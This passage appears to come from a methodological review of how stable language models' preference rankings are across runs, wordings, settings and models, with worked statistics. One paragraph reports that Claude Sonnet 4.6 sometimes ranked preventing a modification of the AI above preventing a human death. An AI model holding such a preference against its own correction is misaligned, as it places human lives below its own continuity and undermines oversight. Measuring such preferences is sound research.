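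$$p + \frac{1-p}{6}$$

If 90% answer it correctly, $p$, the share of careful respondents, is 88%. Suppose offer A comes first in 50% of the answers to the main question. The 12% who answer arbitrarily put A first a third of the time, which accounts for 4 of the 50 percentage points. A's share among careful respondents is therefore (50 - 4) / 88, or 52%.

This assumes that every careful respondent knows the right order, and that people are as careful on the anchor question as on the main one. Neither assumption helps much with a language model whose position bias is present in every run. When a question has an obvious answer, the options differ widely in utility, so a position bonus has the least effect on their order.

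Boresta and colleagues' study includes a test of this kind, with ten additional choices in which one option had both a shorter waiting time and fewer opening hours, making it better on both counts. Qwen3.5-27B chose that option every time in all three roles, but on the real trade-offs it still picked the first-listed option in 69% to 82% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B chose the better option seven to nine times out of ten in each role, and all six of its mistakes occurred when that option was listed second. Passing an easy anchor question is therefore weak evidence about close decisions, although failing one is a clear warning.

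Anchor questions would be more useful for language models if they were harder. A researcher could show a model two job offers, identical except for a small difference in salary, in both orders, and raise the difference until the model picks the better-paid offer half the time when it is listed second. That difference is the position bonus in dollars. With the bonus of 0.7 and the salary weight from the first example, it would be $8,750, and the order of listing could easily decide between any two offers whose overall values differ by less than that.

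## Whether the ranking survives repetition, rewording and a new setting

Shuffling the list deals with the order of listing, but a model's ranking of job offers can change for other reasons too:

| What changes | Example | What a different ranking may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | The same prompt, sent again | Noise, or several orderings behind the answers |
| The wording | "Like more" instead of "prefer" | A measurement problem, if both wordings mean the same |
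| The setting | Ranking the offers for a newspaper column | Possibly a sensible answer to a different question |
| The model | A newer or larger version | A different respondent |

A ranking can change with the setting without being unstable. Someone might take the best-paid job for themselves but recommend a safer one to newspaper readers. A useful check is to ask a question whose answer shouldn't depend on the setting, such as which offer pays the most. If the model's answer to that question changes, the setting is causing errors.

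For all of these comparisons, as for swapped listing orders, the baseline is how far rankings agree when the same prompt is repeated.

### 140 moral statements in strict order

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* provides the most direct evidence on complete rankings. In it, 35 people and 12 models sorted the same 140 moral statements by how much each was worth prioritising as a general principle. They used a Q-sort, a method from psychology in which each column holds a fixed number of statements, so moving one statement up means moving another down.

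The people filled nine columns, from +4 for the highest priority to -4 for the lowest, with 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 places. The models had to return all 140 labels in strict order. A fixed rule then put the first eight statements in column +4, the next 12 in +3, and so on down to the last eight in -4. Each model ranked the list ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, for a total of 240 rankings.

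People can rank a statement low in such a sort without rejecting it. In the most common human viewpoint, column -4, which the instructions describe as "extremely unacceptable", includes the statement that protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society. Most people would agree with most of the 140 statements, but eight have to go in the last column. Many are probably close in value, so a little noise can reorder them.

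The table shows the average correlation between the column scores of two runs, and a measure of resemblance to the human sorts (explained below).

| Model | Agreement between runs, temperature 0 | Agreement, temperature 0.7 | Match with human structure, temperature 0 | Match, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
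| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.00 | 0.93 | undefined | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |
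| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |

Two of GPT-5.1's lists have a correlation of 0.47, which means they put roughly a third of all pairs of statements in opposite orders. Each person sorted the statements only once, so there is no human figure to compare this with.

When the temperature was raised, which should make the lists less alike, only two of the 12 models became less consistent and six became more consistent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each figure is based on ten runs. Still, most of the disagreement among the lists evidently doesn't come from the temperature setting.

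The perfect scores are somewhat suspicious. Qwen3-8B, a small model, returned almost the same order of 140 statements ten times at a temperature of 0.7, so it must have given each label it wrote a probability close to 1. A model that simply copied the labels in order from S001 to S140 would easily produce this result. The researchers kept the prompt template constant and don't describe shuffling the statements, so copying and firm priorities could both explain the agreement scores. Reading one of the lists or shuffling the statements in the prompt would settle the question.

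### Repeatable rankings that don't resemble human ones

The researchers grouped people who had sorted the statements in similar ways and found three shared viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Each statement then has three coordinates, which are its columns in the three viewpoints. For example, the statement that protecting people from physical harm matters even at a personal sacrifice has the coordinates -2, -4 and 3. Two statements are close together in this space if each viewpoint places them in similar columns.

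For each model, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, to derive three coordinates per statement from the ten runs. They then rotated the human arrangement to fit the model's as closely as possible and correlated the two. This correlation, the "match" in the table, never exceeded 0.37. Because the rotation is chosen to maximise the fit, even unrelated arrangements of 140 statements would score roughly 0.1, so the lowest scores show no resemblance. A second measure, which compares the distances between statements, peaked at 0.18.

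These numbers are hard to interpret. The human coordinates describe how people with different views disagree, while the model's describe how one model's lists vary from run to run. If that variation is only noise, there is no reason for it to resemble human disagreement. A very consistent model also produces almost no variation to analyse, and in the "undefined" cases the lists varied too little to calculate three coordinates. At a temperature of 0, the three least consistent models had the three highest matches, which may reflect the method more than the models' values.

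The researchers also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem: they correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it resembled most. Across all 12 models and both temperatures, the median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. A random order of 140 statements would produce a correlation above about 0.18 one time in 20, so many of these models' rankings are hard to distinguish from random ones by this measure.

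This comparison includes Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave almost the same ranking of the statements each time, but their rankings did not closely match people's.

### What happened when the wording changed

The researchers also reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1 and collected three rankings per wording. The correlation between the average rankings for different wordings was only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

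Since GPT-5.1 is so noisy, noise might seem to be enough to explain this. If single runs correlate at $r$, two separate averages of $k$ runs from the same prompt should correlate at about

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r} = \frac{3 \times 0.48}{1 + 2 \times 0.48} \approx 0.73$$

The observed correlations are far below 0.73, so the wording must have changed the ranking. Dividing them by 0.73 to correct roughly for noise raises them to 0.14 and 0.41. The exact numbers are unreliable because there were only three runs per wording and one model, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

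Choices between two films were much less sensitive. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral chose between two films at a time from a set of 200. The temperature was 0 and the listing order was randomised. Each model answered 4,000 questions in each of five runs, and the researchers turned each run into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit for pairs.

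The average correlation between two runs ranged from 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Little of the disagreement came from random answers, because the models gave the same answer to an identical question at least 96% of the time. Most of it probably came from the choice of pairs, which differed between runs, and from the listing order.

The choices were also fairly consistent. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 16% to 20% in simulations from the fitted weights and 25% for coin flips. The logit predicts too many cycles, probably because it assumes independent noise in every choice, while a model at a temperature of 0 has almost none.

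The researchers then asked the larger model from each company which film it preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. Each ranking again used 4,000 choices, and the rankings from the three questions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 on average. Repeated runs of a single question agreed about as closely, so changing the wording had little or no effect beyond noise.

A fourth question asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience. The resulting rankings correlated with those from the other questions at only 0.26 to 0.31. The models were answering a different question, as a film critic might well do. A researcher who treats "recommend" as a synonym for "prefer" could therefore report a ranking that would look quite different under the other word.

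Wording can also affect how well the choices fit a single ranking. When Blumer and colleagues asked about pairs of names, 10% to 28% of choices contradicted the best-fitting order, depending on the wording and excluding one outlier. One of the two least consistent wordings asked which name the model would "personally endorse", but the other was an ordinary request to identify the preferred option, so it would have been hard to predict which wordings would produce inconsistent choices.

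### Moving the question into a real task

People rarely ask a chatbot directly to compare two countries and are more likely to ask for an article or a script that involves such a comparison. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' comparisons change when they are part of a writing task like this. Five models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people, and two were more factual: which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy.

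The models answered each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Every pair appeared 20 times in each listing order, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model.

For each question and each pair of settings, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed. They did in 37% of the 300 tests, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B to compare the effect of the setting with smaller changes:

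| Change, Llama 3.3 70B | Tests with a significant difference | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 (37%) | 0.924 |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.985 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 0.976 to 0.993 |

About 5% of such tests come out significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect on the choices. The effect of wording was small, but it might have been larger with bolder rewording. Most of the paraphrases, such as "You are producing a news article", replaced only a verb or two.

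The significance tests show how easily an effect can be detected, not its size. On the matters of taste, most of each ranking survived a new setting, with a country moving by about one place out of 15 on average and by six at most.

Whether these shifts are reasonable depends on the question. A model writing a video script may pick the country that makes for a better video, much as the models in the film study picked crowd-pleasers for a general audience. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. But at least some of the effect looks like error. The correct answer to a question about life expectancy doesn't depend on the setting, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on that question differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of settings. Across all models, the two factual questions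 produced significant differences in 31% of tests, compared with 40% for matters of taste.

All five models favoured countries of the Global North more than they did on average when the question had no setting, and less in video scripts. These results don't support treating the question without a setting as neutral. A researcher who asks only that question is measuring preferences in one particular setting, which may not be typical.

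The same researchers had the models choose between 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved and changes to AI systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing a human death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing video scripts, and for none in the other three settings. A safety test that used only one of these settings could easily miss or exaggerate this preference.

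Trade-offs between outcomes also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure probably overstates the effect, because the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest, even if the setting makes no difference. Utilities close to zero may inflate it further, because they can inflate any ratio of weights. Repeating one setting five times would show how much of the 2.47 comes from noise.

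### Other sizes and versions of the model

A change of model can matter more than a change of prompt. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave nine open-weight models a description of an air traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 possible destinations, and asked them to assign a probability to each destination. A typical answer gave most airports no probability, so it shows which destinations the model puts first but isn't a complete ranking.

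Huang and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when the sets are identical and grows as they overlap less.

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B and 405B | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B and 70B | 0.47 |
| Llama 70B and 405B | 0.36 |
| Travellers of different ages | 0.33 |
| Regional airport and large hub | 0.31 |
| Travellers with different education | 0.26 |
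| With and without a description of the traveller | 0.13 |

The 70B and 405B versions of Llama agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the travellers, and the 8B and 70B versions agreed for only 5%. The larger models therefore differed from the smaller one in more than precision.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They acknowledge that the difference between the two largest Llama models is not clearly bigger than the effect of age. For a single departure airport, the differences between Llama sizes shrink to between 0.17 and 0.33, similar to those for Qwen and Mistral (0.14 to 0.28). The prompt changes in the table also change details such as age rather than the wording. A 20-year-old and a 60-year-old may well fly to different places, so a model that ignored age would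 be less useful rather than more stable. The researchers separately tested five paraphrases, which changed summary measures such as the spread of the probabilities by about 10%.

In the film study, model size affected the strength of a preference but not its direction. All eight models usually chose critically acclaimed films over commercial hits that critics had ignored, and within each company the larger model did so more often. For example, GPT-5.4 chose the acclaimed film 88% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 Nano.

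Models of the same size can differ too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a psychological questionnaire to Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and match human preferences. Afterwards, the model rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. These were ratings, but rankings may also change with training, and providers often update their models. In the Q-sort study, agreement between runs rose from 0.47 in GPT-5.1 to 0.73 in GPT-5.2, so even a minor update can change how repeatable the rankings are.

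### Why the studies disagree about wording

Rewording the prompt nearly destroyed GPT-5.1's ranking of moral statements, but hardly affected the rankings of films and countries. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Study | Items shown at once | Data behind each ranking | Correlation between wordings | Correlation expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, GPT-5.1 | 140 | 3 lists | 0.10 and 0.30 | about 0.73 |
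| *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, four models | 2 | About 40 choices per film | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Trhlik and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 560 choices per country | 0.985 | about 0.99 |

The number of alternatives the model sees at once is a more likely explanation than the total number, which can't be the whole explanation because there were more films than moral statements. To rank 140 statements, a model has to keep track of all of them while writing a long list, and it may fall back on a shortcut, such as grouping them by topic. A small change in the prompt could then lead to a different shortcut and rearrange the entire list. This is much less likely when the model is choosing between two films.

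Aggregation explains part of the gap, because random errors cancel when a ranking combines many answers. Single GPT-5.1 lists correlate at 0.48, but by the formula above, two averages of ten lists each would correlate at about 0.90. So the same model could look unreliable in one paper and very reliable in another. But GPT-5.1's results for different wordings still differed widely after correcting for noise.

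The questionnaires that Lopez-Sola and colleagues used show a similar pattern. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant barely changed its scores on scales that average 5 to 15 ratings, but had a larger effect on a second survey that was scored answer by answer. The second survey also covered different topics, such as authority and the source of morality, so averaging may not be the only reason for the difference.

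The stability of a ranking also depends on the items being ranked. The films ranged from *The Godfather* to *The Angry Birds Movie*, and rankings of such different items are hard to change. The moral statements were nearly all agreeable, so their order was probably easier to change. The researchers reworded the prompt only for GPT-5.1, which had the least repeatable rankings of the 12 models in the Q-sort study. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings might have been much more stable under rewording.

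These studies can't show which difference matters most because too many change at once. An experiment could separate them by giving one model the same 15 statements, both as a list and in pairs, with the same set of paraphrases. It is safest to assume that the ranking of a long list in a single answer is sensitive to wording unless a test shows otherwise.

### Reporting stability

A report should give separate figures for runs, wordings, settings and models, and state how much data went into each ranking.

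There is no agreed threshold for a stable ranking. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search results in Brazilian Portuguese, follows a convention from the information retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees. It treats two rankings as equivalent if Kendall's tau is at least 0.9, which means they disagree on at most 5% of pairs, and as noticeably different if tau is below 0.8, which means they disagree on more than 10%. Voorhees's convention is for rankings of search systems. Rankings of job offers should be judged by whether the disagreements affect the decision.

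A high correlation can conceal a large change at the top. Across the 50 outcomes that Trhlik and colleagues tested, rankings from different settings correlated at 0.96 on average, which sounds almost perfect. But if the top outcome fell to 28th place and everything else stayed in order, the correlation would still be 0.96:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times (27^2 + 27 \times 1^2)}{50 \times (50^2 - 1)} = 0.96$$

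Kendall's tau would also be 0.96, well above the threshold for equivalence. In the actual data, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The overall figure is high largely because it includes comparisons that no setting would reverse, such as saving a life versus owing money. Within the human lives category, the correlation between the two most different settings averaged 0.71 across the five models and fell to 0.42 for Qwen3-30B.

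*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem when ranking prompts by how well models performed with them. The rankings often correlated well across random seeds, but the best prompt kept changing. Huang and colleagues found instead that the most likely destinations settled after a few answers, while unlikely ones kept appearing and disappearing. A single correlation can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should also report how often the first choice stays the same, how much the top few overlap, and how far each alternative moves.

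Averages over many questions can mislead in a similar way. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models scored how important personal characteristics were for predicting survey answers, and the researchers turned the scores into rankings. They measured agreement between runs with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. The average values of $W$ were between 0.25 and 0.5, but Llama 3.3 70B reproduced its ranking almost perfectly for some survey questions and poorly for others.

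Kendall's $W$ needs its own baseline, because unrelated rankings don't give a value of zero. With $m$ runs, the average Spearman correlation between two of them is

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With five runs, a $W$ of 0.25 would mean an average correlation of 0.06 between runs, and a $W$ of 0.5 would mean 0.38. This conversion depends on the number of runs, so a report of $W$ has to include that number.

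Agreement between runs is different from consistency within a run. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) measured both for three models on four datasets. Qwen had the best agreement between runs and the worst consistency within them, while LLaMA was the most consistent within runs but never had the best agreement between them. A model can contradict itself the same way in every run, so a stability test can't replace a test for cycles.

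## What repeated answers from one model are a sample of

Suppose a language model ranks job offer A above B in 700 of 1,000 runs of the same prompt. The textbook standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000}$, or 1.4 percentage points. If these were answers from 1,000 randomly sampled people, another sample from the same population would usually give a result within a few points of 70%. For the model, the standard error only describes how much the result would vary if the same prompt were run another 1,000 times. A different wording, list of offers or model could give 20%.

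### What the standard error covers

Lin (2025) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that separate runs of one prompt may be independent draws from the model's output distribution, but they aren't independent in the way different people's answers are, because every run comes from the same parameters and training. Lin concludes that a model is neither an individual participant nor a population, so statistics designed for either need a new justification when applied to a model.

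What a standard error means therefore depends on what the researcher varied and treated as a random draw:

| What varies | What the standard error covers |
|---|---|
| Runs of one prompt | Sending the same prompt again |
| Wordings | Other prompts that ask the same thing |
| Listing orders | Other shuffles of the same list |
| Sets of alternatives | Other lists put together in the same way |
| Personas | Other personas of the same kind, on the same model |
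| Models | Other models of the same kind |

Listing orders are the easiest to sample, because the researcher can list them all (720 for six offers) and draw from them at random. Wordings are harder because nobody has a complete list of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires at least that the variants keep the same task and answer format, so that they all measure the same thing. It treats items, wordings and repeats as random draws, whose errors shrink as a study grows. The effects of the model and the temperature don't shrink with more data from the same setup, so the paper recommends reporting how the results change under other settings.

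Researchers have long overlooked the choice of items. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies to language models a warning that the psychologist Herbert Clark gave in 1973. Suppose two experimenters test whether people do a task better with nouns or with verbs. Each uses a different list of words and plenty of participants, and they get significant results in opposite directions. Both have good evidence about their own words but very little about nouns and verbs in general. Similarly, a researcher who has a model rank the same six offers 10,000 times has good evidence about those six offers but very little about offers in general.

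Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked six models 20 times each which of two business plans was better. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked plan A every time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 15% of the time, and the other four picked it between 75% and 85% of the time. The average across models is 73%. If all 120 answers were independent, the standard error of that average would be 4 points. If the models are the sample, there are only six observations and the standard error is 12 points. The 95% interval then runs from 42% to over 100%, which suggests that six models are too few for this calculation.

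Adding more models improves reliability only slowly. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, a test at the nominal 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time with panels of 11 to 20 models. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only. Models also share training data and methods, and *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether even different models count as independent systems.

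### How much information 1,000 runs contain

Survey statisticians have a formula for answers that come in clusters, such as pupils from the same school. If $n$ answers come in clusters of $m$, they contain as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

independent answers. The denominator is Leslie Kish's *design effect*. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, so it is close to 1 when answers within a cluster are nearly identical and the clusters differ.

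Let each wording of the prompt be a cluster, with $\rho = 0.9$. For 1,000 runs of one wording, the design effect is $1 + 0.9 \times 999 = 900.1$, so the effective sample size is 1.1 independent answers. A million runs would still give 1.1, because the effective sample size of a single cluster can't exceed $1/\rho$. The standard error of the 70% rises from 1.4 percentage points to 43, so the researcher knows almost nothing about what results other wordings would give.

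The figure of 1.1 applies only if the researcher wants to generalise to a population of wordings from which this one was randomly drawn. If the researcher wants to know how the model answers this exact prompt, differences between wordings don't matter, and 1,000 runs count as 1,000. Neither number is right for generalising to a population of people, because the prompt isn't a random draw from that population.

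A researcher also needs answers to more than one wording to estimate $\rho$, because a single wording leaves nothing to compare. A rank correlation of 0.9 between two lists can't replace that estimate, since it measures how far the runs agree on the order of the offers and not how much the wordings differ.

Spreading the same 1,000 runs over more wordings makes an enormous difference:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Effective number of answers ($\rho = 0.9$) |
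|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 22 |
| 200 | 5 | 217 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Paraphrases of one question are related, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every answer to them into a single cluster. Counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold for one of its measurements.

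When both runs and models vary, a pilot study can show which to add. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, uses generalizability theory, which splits the variance by source. In its formula, the reliability of the differences between prompts is

$$\frac{V}{V + \dfrac{V_{\text{run}}}{r} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{rk}}$$

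for $r$ runs and $k$ models. Here $V$ is the real variation between prompts, $V_{\text{run}}$ and $V_{\text{model}}$ are the variation in those differences from run to run and from model to model, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains. The same arithmetic works for differences between job offers. If the four variances are 1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, then 100 runs of one model give a reliability of 0.66, while a single run from each of five models gives 0.78.

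When a model's repeated answers are used to estimate how people would answer, more runs can make the result worse. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people would answer yes but the simulated answers average 60%. With ten simulated answers, an ordinary 95% interval is about 60% plus or minus 30 points, which includes the true value of 40%. With 1,000, the interval narrows to 60% plus or minus 3 points, which excludes it.

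Their remedy is to limit the number of simulated answers used in the analysis. The researcher simulates answers to earlier questions that real people have answered, then finds the largest number of simulated answers at which slightly widened intervals still contain nearly all the human results. They call this number the model's effective human sample size. It holds on average across similar questions, so the method needs human data and a new question that resembles the old ones.

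### When every run returns the same list

Many models give the same ranking again and again. If A, B, C comes back every time, the Plackett-Luce model breaks down. Set the utilities to $2g$, $g$ and 0, so that neighbouring offers are $g$ apart. The probability of the observed list is then:

| Gap $g$ | Probability of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.763 |
| 5 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.9999 |

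Widening the gaps between the weights always makes this list more probable, so no finite set of weights fits best. The same is true of two offers when one wins every time. More runs that return the same list don't help, because wider gaps make each of them more probable too.

The weights are finite exactly when a chain of wins leads from each offer to every other, a condition that *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) attributes to Ford. In this example, A never loses, so no chain leads back to it and the condition fails.

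A single list in the order C, B, A would satisfy the condition, but the result would depend heavily on that one run. For example, with two offers, one loss in 1,000 gives a gap of $\ln(999/1)$, or 6.9, and two losses give 6.2.

In this case, the R package described in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) stops with an error if the user requests pure maximum likelihood. Otherwise it can add artificial rankings that link all the items, which makes the weights finite. An estimate that penalises large weights has a similar effect, as does a Bayesian estimate with a prior in which very large weights are unlikely.

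All of these methods return a number, but the number comes largely from the method. Suppose A beats B in every run, and the prior for the gap is a normal distribution around zero. The most probable gap is:

| Runs, all won by A | Prior standard deviation 1 | Prior standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The model behaved identically in all four cases. Its answers determine the order of the offers, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the prior and the number of runs. A Bayesian interval has the same problem at its upper end, because gaps of 10 and 20 fit the data almost equally well and only the prior makes 10 more probable. Refitting with a wider prior will show this dependence. If the gaps grow, it is better to report only the order.

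### Weights from a model that never varies

A researcher can still learn the trade-offs of a model that always gives the same answer to the same question by changing the offers. For example, a model might score every offer with the weights used earlier, 0.8 per $10,000 of salary and -0.4 per ten minutes of commuting, and always rank the offers by score. If one of two offers has a commute ten minutes longer, this model will always rank it second when it pays $4,000 more and first when it pays $6,000 more. Ten minutes of commuting therefore offsets between $4,000 and $6,000 of salary in the model's rankings, and pairs with extra pay close to $5,000 will narrow the range further.

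Every comparison adds an inequality, $\beta \cdot x_i > \beta \cdot x_j$ when $i$ ranks above $j$. Together the inequalities determine the ratio of the weights but not their size, because weights of 8 and -4 satisfy them as well as 0.8 and -0.4. If the formula is exactly right, the likelihood still keeps rising as the weights grow.

The weights become finite when the formula is slightly wrong. Suppose the language model also counts days at home, which vary between offers but which the researcher left out. It then sometimes prefers an offer that pays $4,000 more because that offer also includes more days at home. A logit with only salary and commute fits this variation as random noise. In a survey of people, the error would also include differences in taste between people. Here a single chooser always makes the same choice between the same offers, so the error measures what the formula leaves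 out, such as a missing attribute or a salary effect that levels off.

Repeating some of the lists will show whether the error is mostly random variation in the answers or misfit. If the logit gives one of two offers a 70% chance, two answers to the same pair should agree only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. If they agree 99% of the time, nearly all the error is misfit. The 70% is then the share of pairs with those differences in salary and commute in which the offer wins, not the share of customers who would choose it. New lists or a better formula can improve such an estimate, but more runs of the old lists can't.

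The size of the weights also depends on the temperature, since halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between two labels. Camuffo and colleagues give the standard formula, in which the probability of each possible next fragment of text is proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the model's internal score and $T$ is the temperature. If A's score exceeds B's by 2, the model picks A over B 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. At 0.1, it would pick B about once in 500 million runs, so the researcher would again get identical answers and infinite weights. If the model reasons before answering, the temperature also changes the reasoning, which makes the effect harder to predict.

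Some providers reveal these probabilities, so a single query gives the number that 1,000 runs only estimate. That number can still vary between identical queries. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, its probability of choosing plan A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, or from 0.75 to 2.4 in log-odds, the unit of the weights.

### Clusters, mixed models and mixtures

Lin separates the *unit of observation*, a single answer, from the *unit of analysis*, the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. If a researcher averages 20 runs per wording and compares the averages, the wording is the unit of analysis. Averaging is the simplest way to handle clusters, and it gives the same result as more elaborate methods when each wording has the same number of runs.

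A researcher who wants to keep every answer can cluster the standard errors instead. Rankings split into pairs need clustering even when no runs are repeated. Robinson and colleagues count four ranked profiles as four observations, not as the 12 rows they expand into. Ordinary clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and Lin recommends versions with a small-sample correction when there are fewer than about 20.

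Clustering corrects the standard errors but still assumes one set of weights. A *mixed logit* gives each unit its own weights, drawn from a distribution whose average and spread the researcher estimates. In a survey of people, a salary weight with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 means that some people care much more about pay than others. For a language model, the 0.4 describes how much the salary weight varies with the wording of the prompt if each wording is a unit, or with the persona description if each persona is a unit.

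The run is usually a poor choice of unit, because a researcher normally needs several rankings from the same unit to tell its own weights from noise, and a fresh run provides only one. Asking for several lists in one conversation produces more rankings, but the earlier answers are then in the model's context, and it may repeat them.

A *mixture model* replaces the smooth distribution with a few groups, each with its own weights, like the several latent orderings that Chawla and colleagues found. It suits a language model that switches between two ways of ranking. With either method, a wrong utility formula can make the weights appear to vary between units when they don't. If the effect of salary levels off, for instance, pay will appear to have less weight in units that happened to include high salaries.

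### Personas as a source of variety

Researchers usually get more varied answers by having the model answer as different people. When Camuffo and colleagues told the model to judge the two business plans as an environmental activist instead of a founder, its answers moved by 85 percentage points. Personas also let a researcher estimate how a weight changes with age or income, which isn't possible with runs of a single prompt.

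A thousand personas on one model are not a thousand independent respondents, because adding personas does not average out any tendency of the model that they all share. The average of many people's guesses is usually better than most of the individual guesses because their errors cancel. Lin cites an experiment in which simulated people failed to reproduce this wisdom-of-crowds effect because their errors were not independent.

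Prompt wording can also affect every persona at once. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) deals with simulated surveys in which personas' answers shift systematically between prompts that mean the same thing. In an ordinary test, a difference between two prompts could then look like a difference between two products.

Without personas, the spread of answers across runs doesn't match the human spread either. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* collected 200 answers to each description and found that models trained to follow instructions varied less than people did. Base models, which lack this training, were more erratic and gave far more invalid answers, so their greater spread is weak evidence of human-like variety.

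Giving a model personas can make its answers vary too much between groups and too little within them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured how much of the variation in survey answers came from attributes such as those in the persona description. For Claude Sonnet, the attributes explained significantly more of the variation than they do among people for all 32 combinations of question and attribute from the World Values Survey, and for 10 of 12 from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States. Claude Haiku and Llama 70B were similar, at 31 of 32 each on the first survey. The simulated people follow their descriptions too closely, since real people of the same age and background disagree a lot.

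#### A noodle experiment from 2010

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole spread of models' answers with unpublished survey data that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of three brands, and said whether they would buy, which brand, and how many packs. The researchers wrote a persona for each respondent and put the same questions to ten models.

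For the number of packs, they measured the distance between the human and simulated answers, which is how many packs the average answer would have to move for the two distributions to match:

| Answers | Average distance from people's answers, in packs |
|---|---|
| All human answers pooled, ignoring the promotion | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.97 |
| Everyone buys the human average for that promotion | 2.67 |
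| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.98 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next 8B, the worst model | 3.16 |

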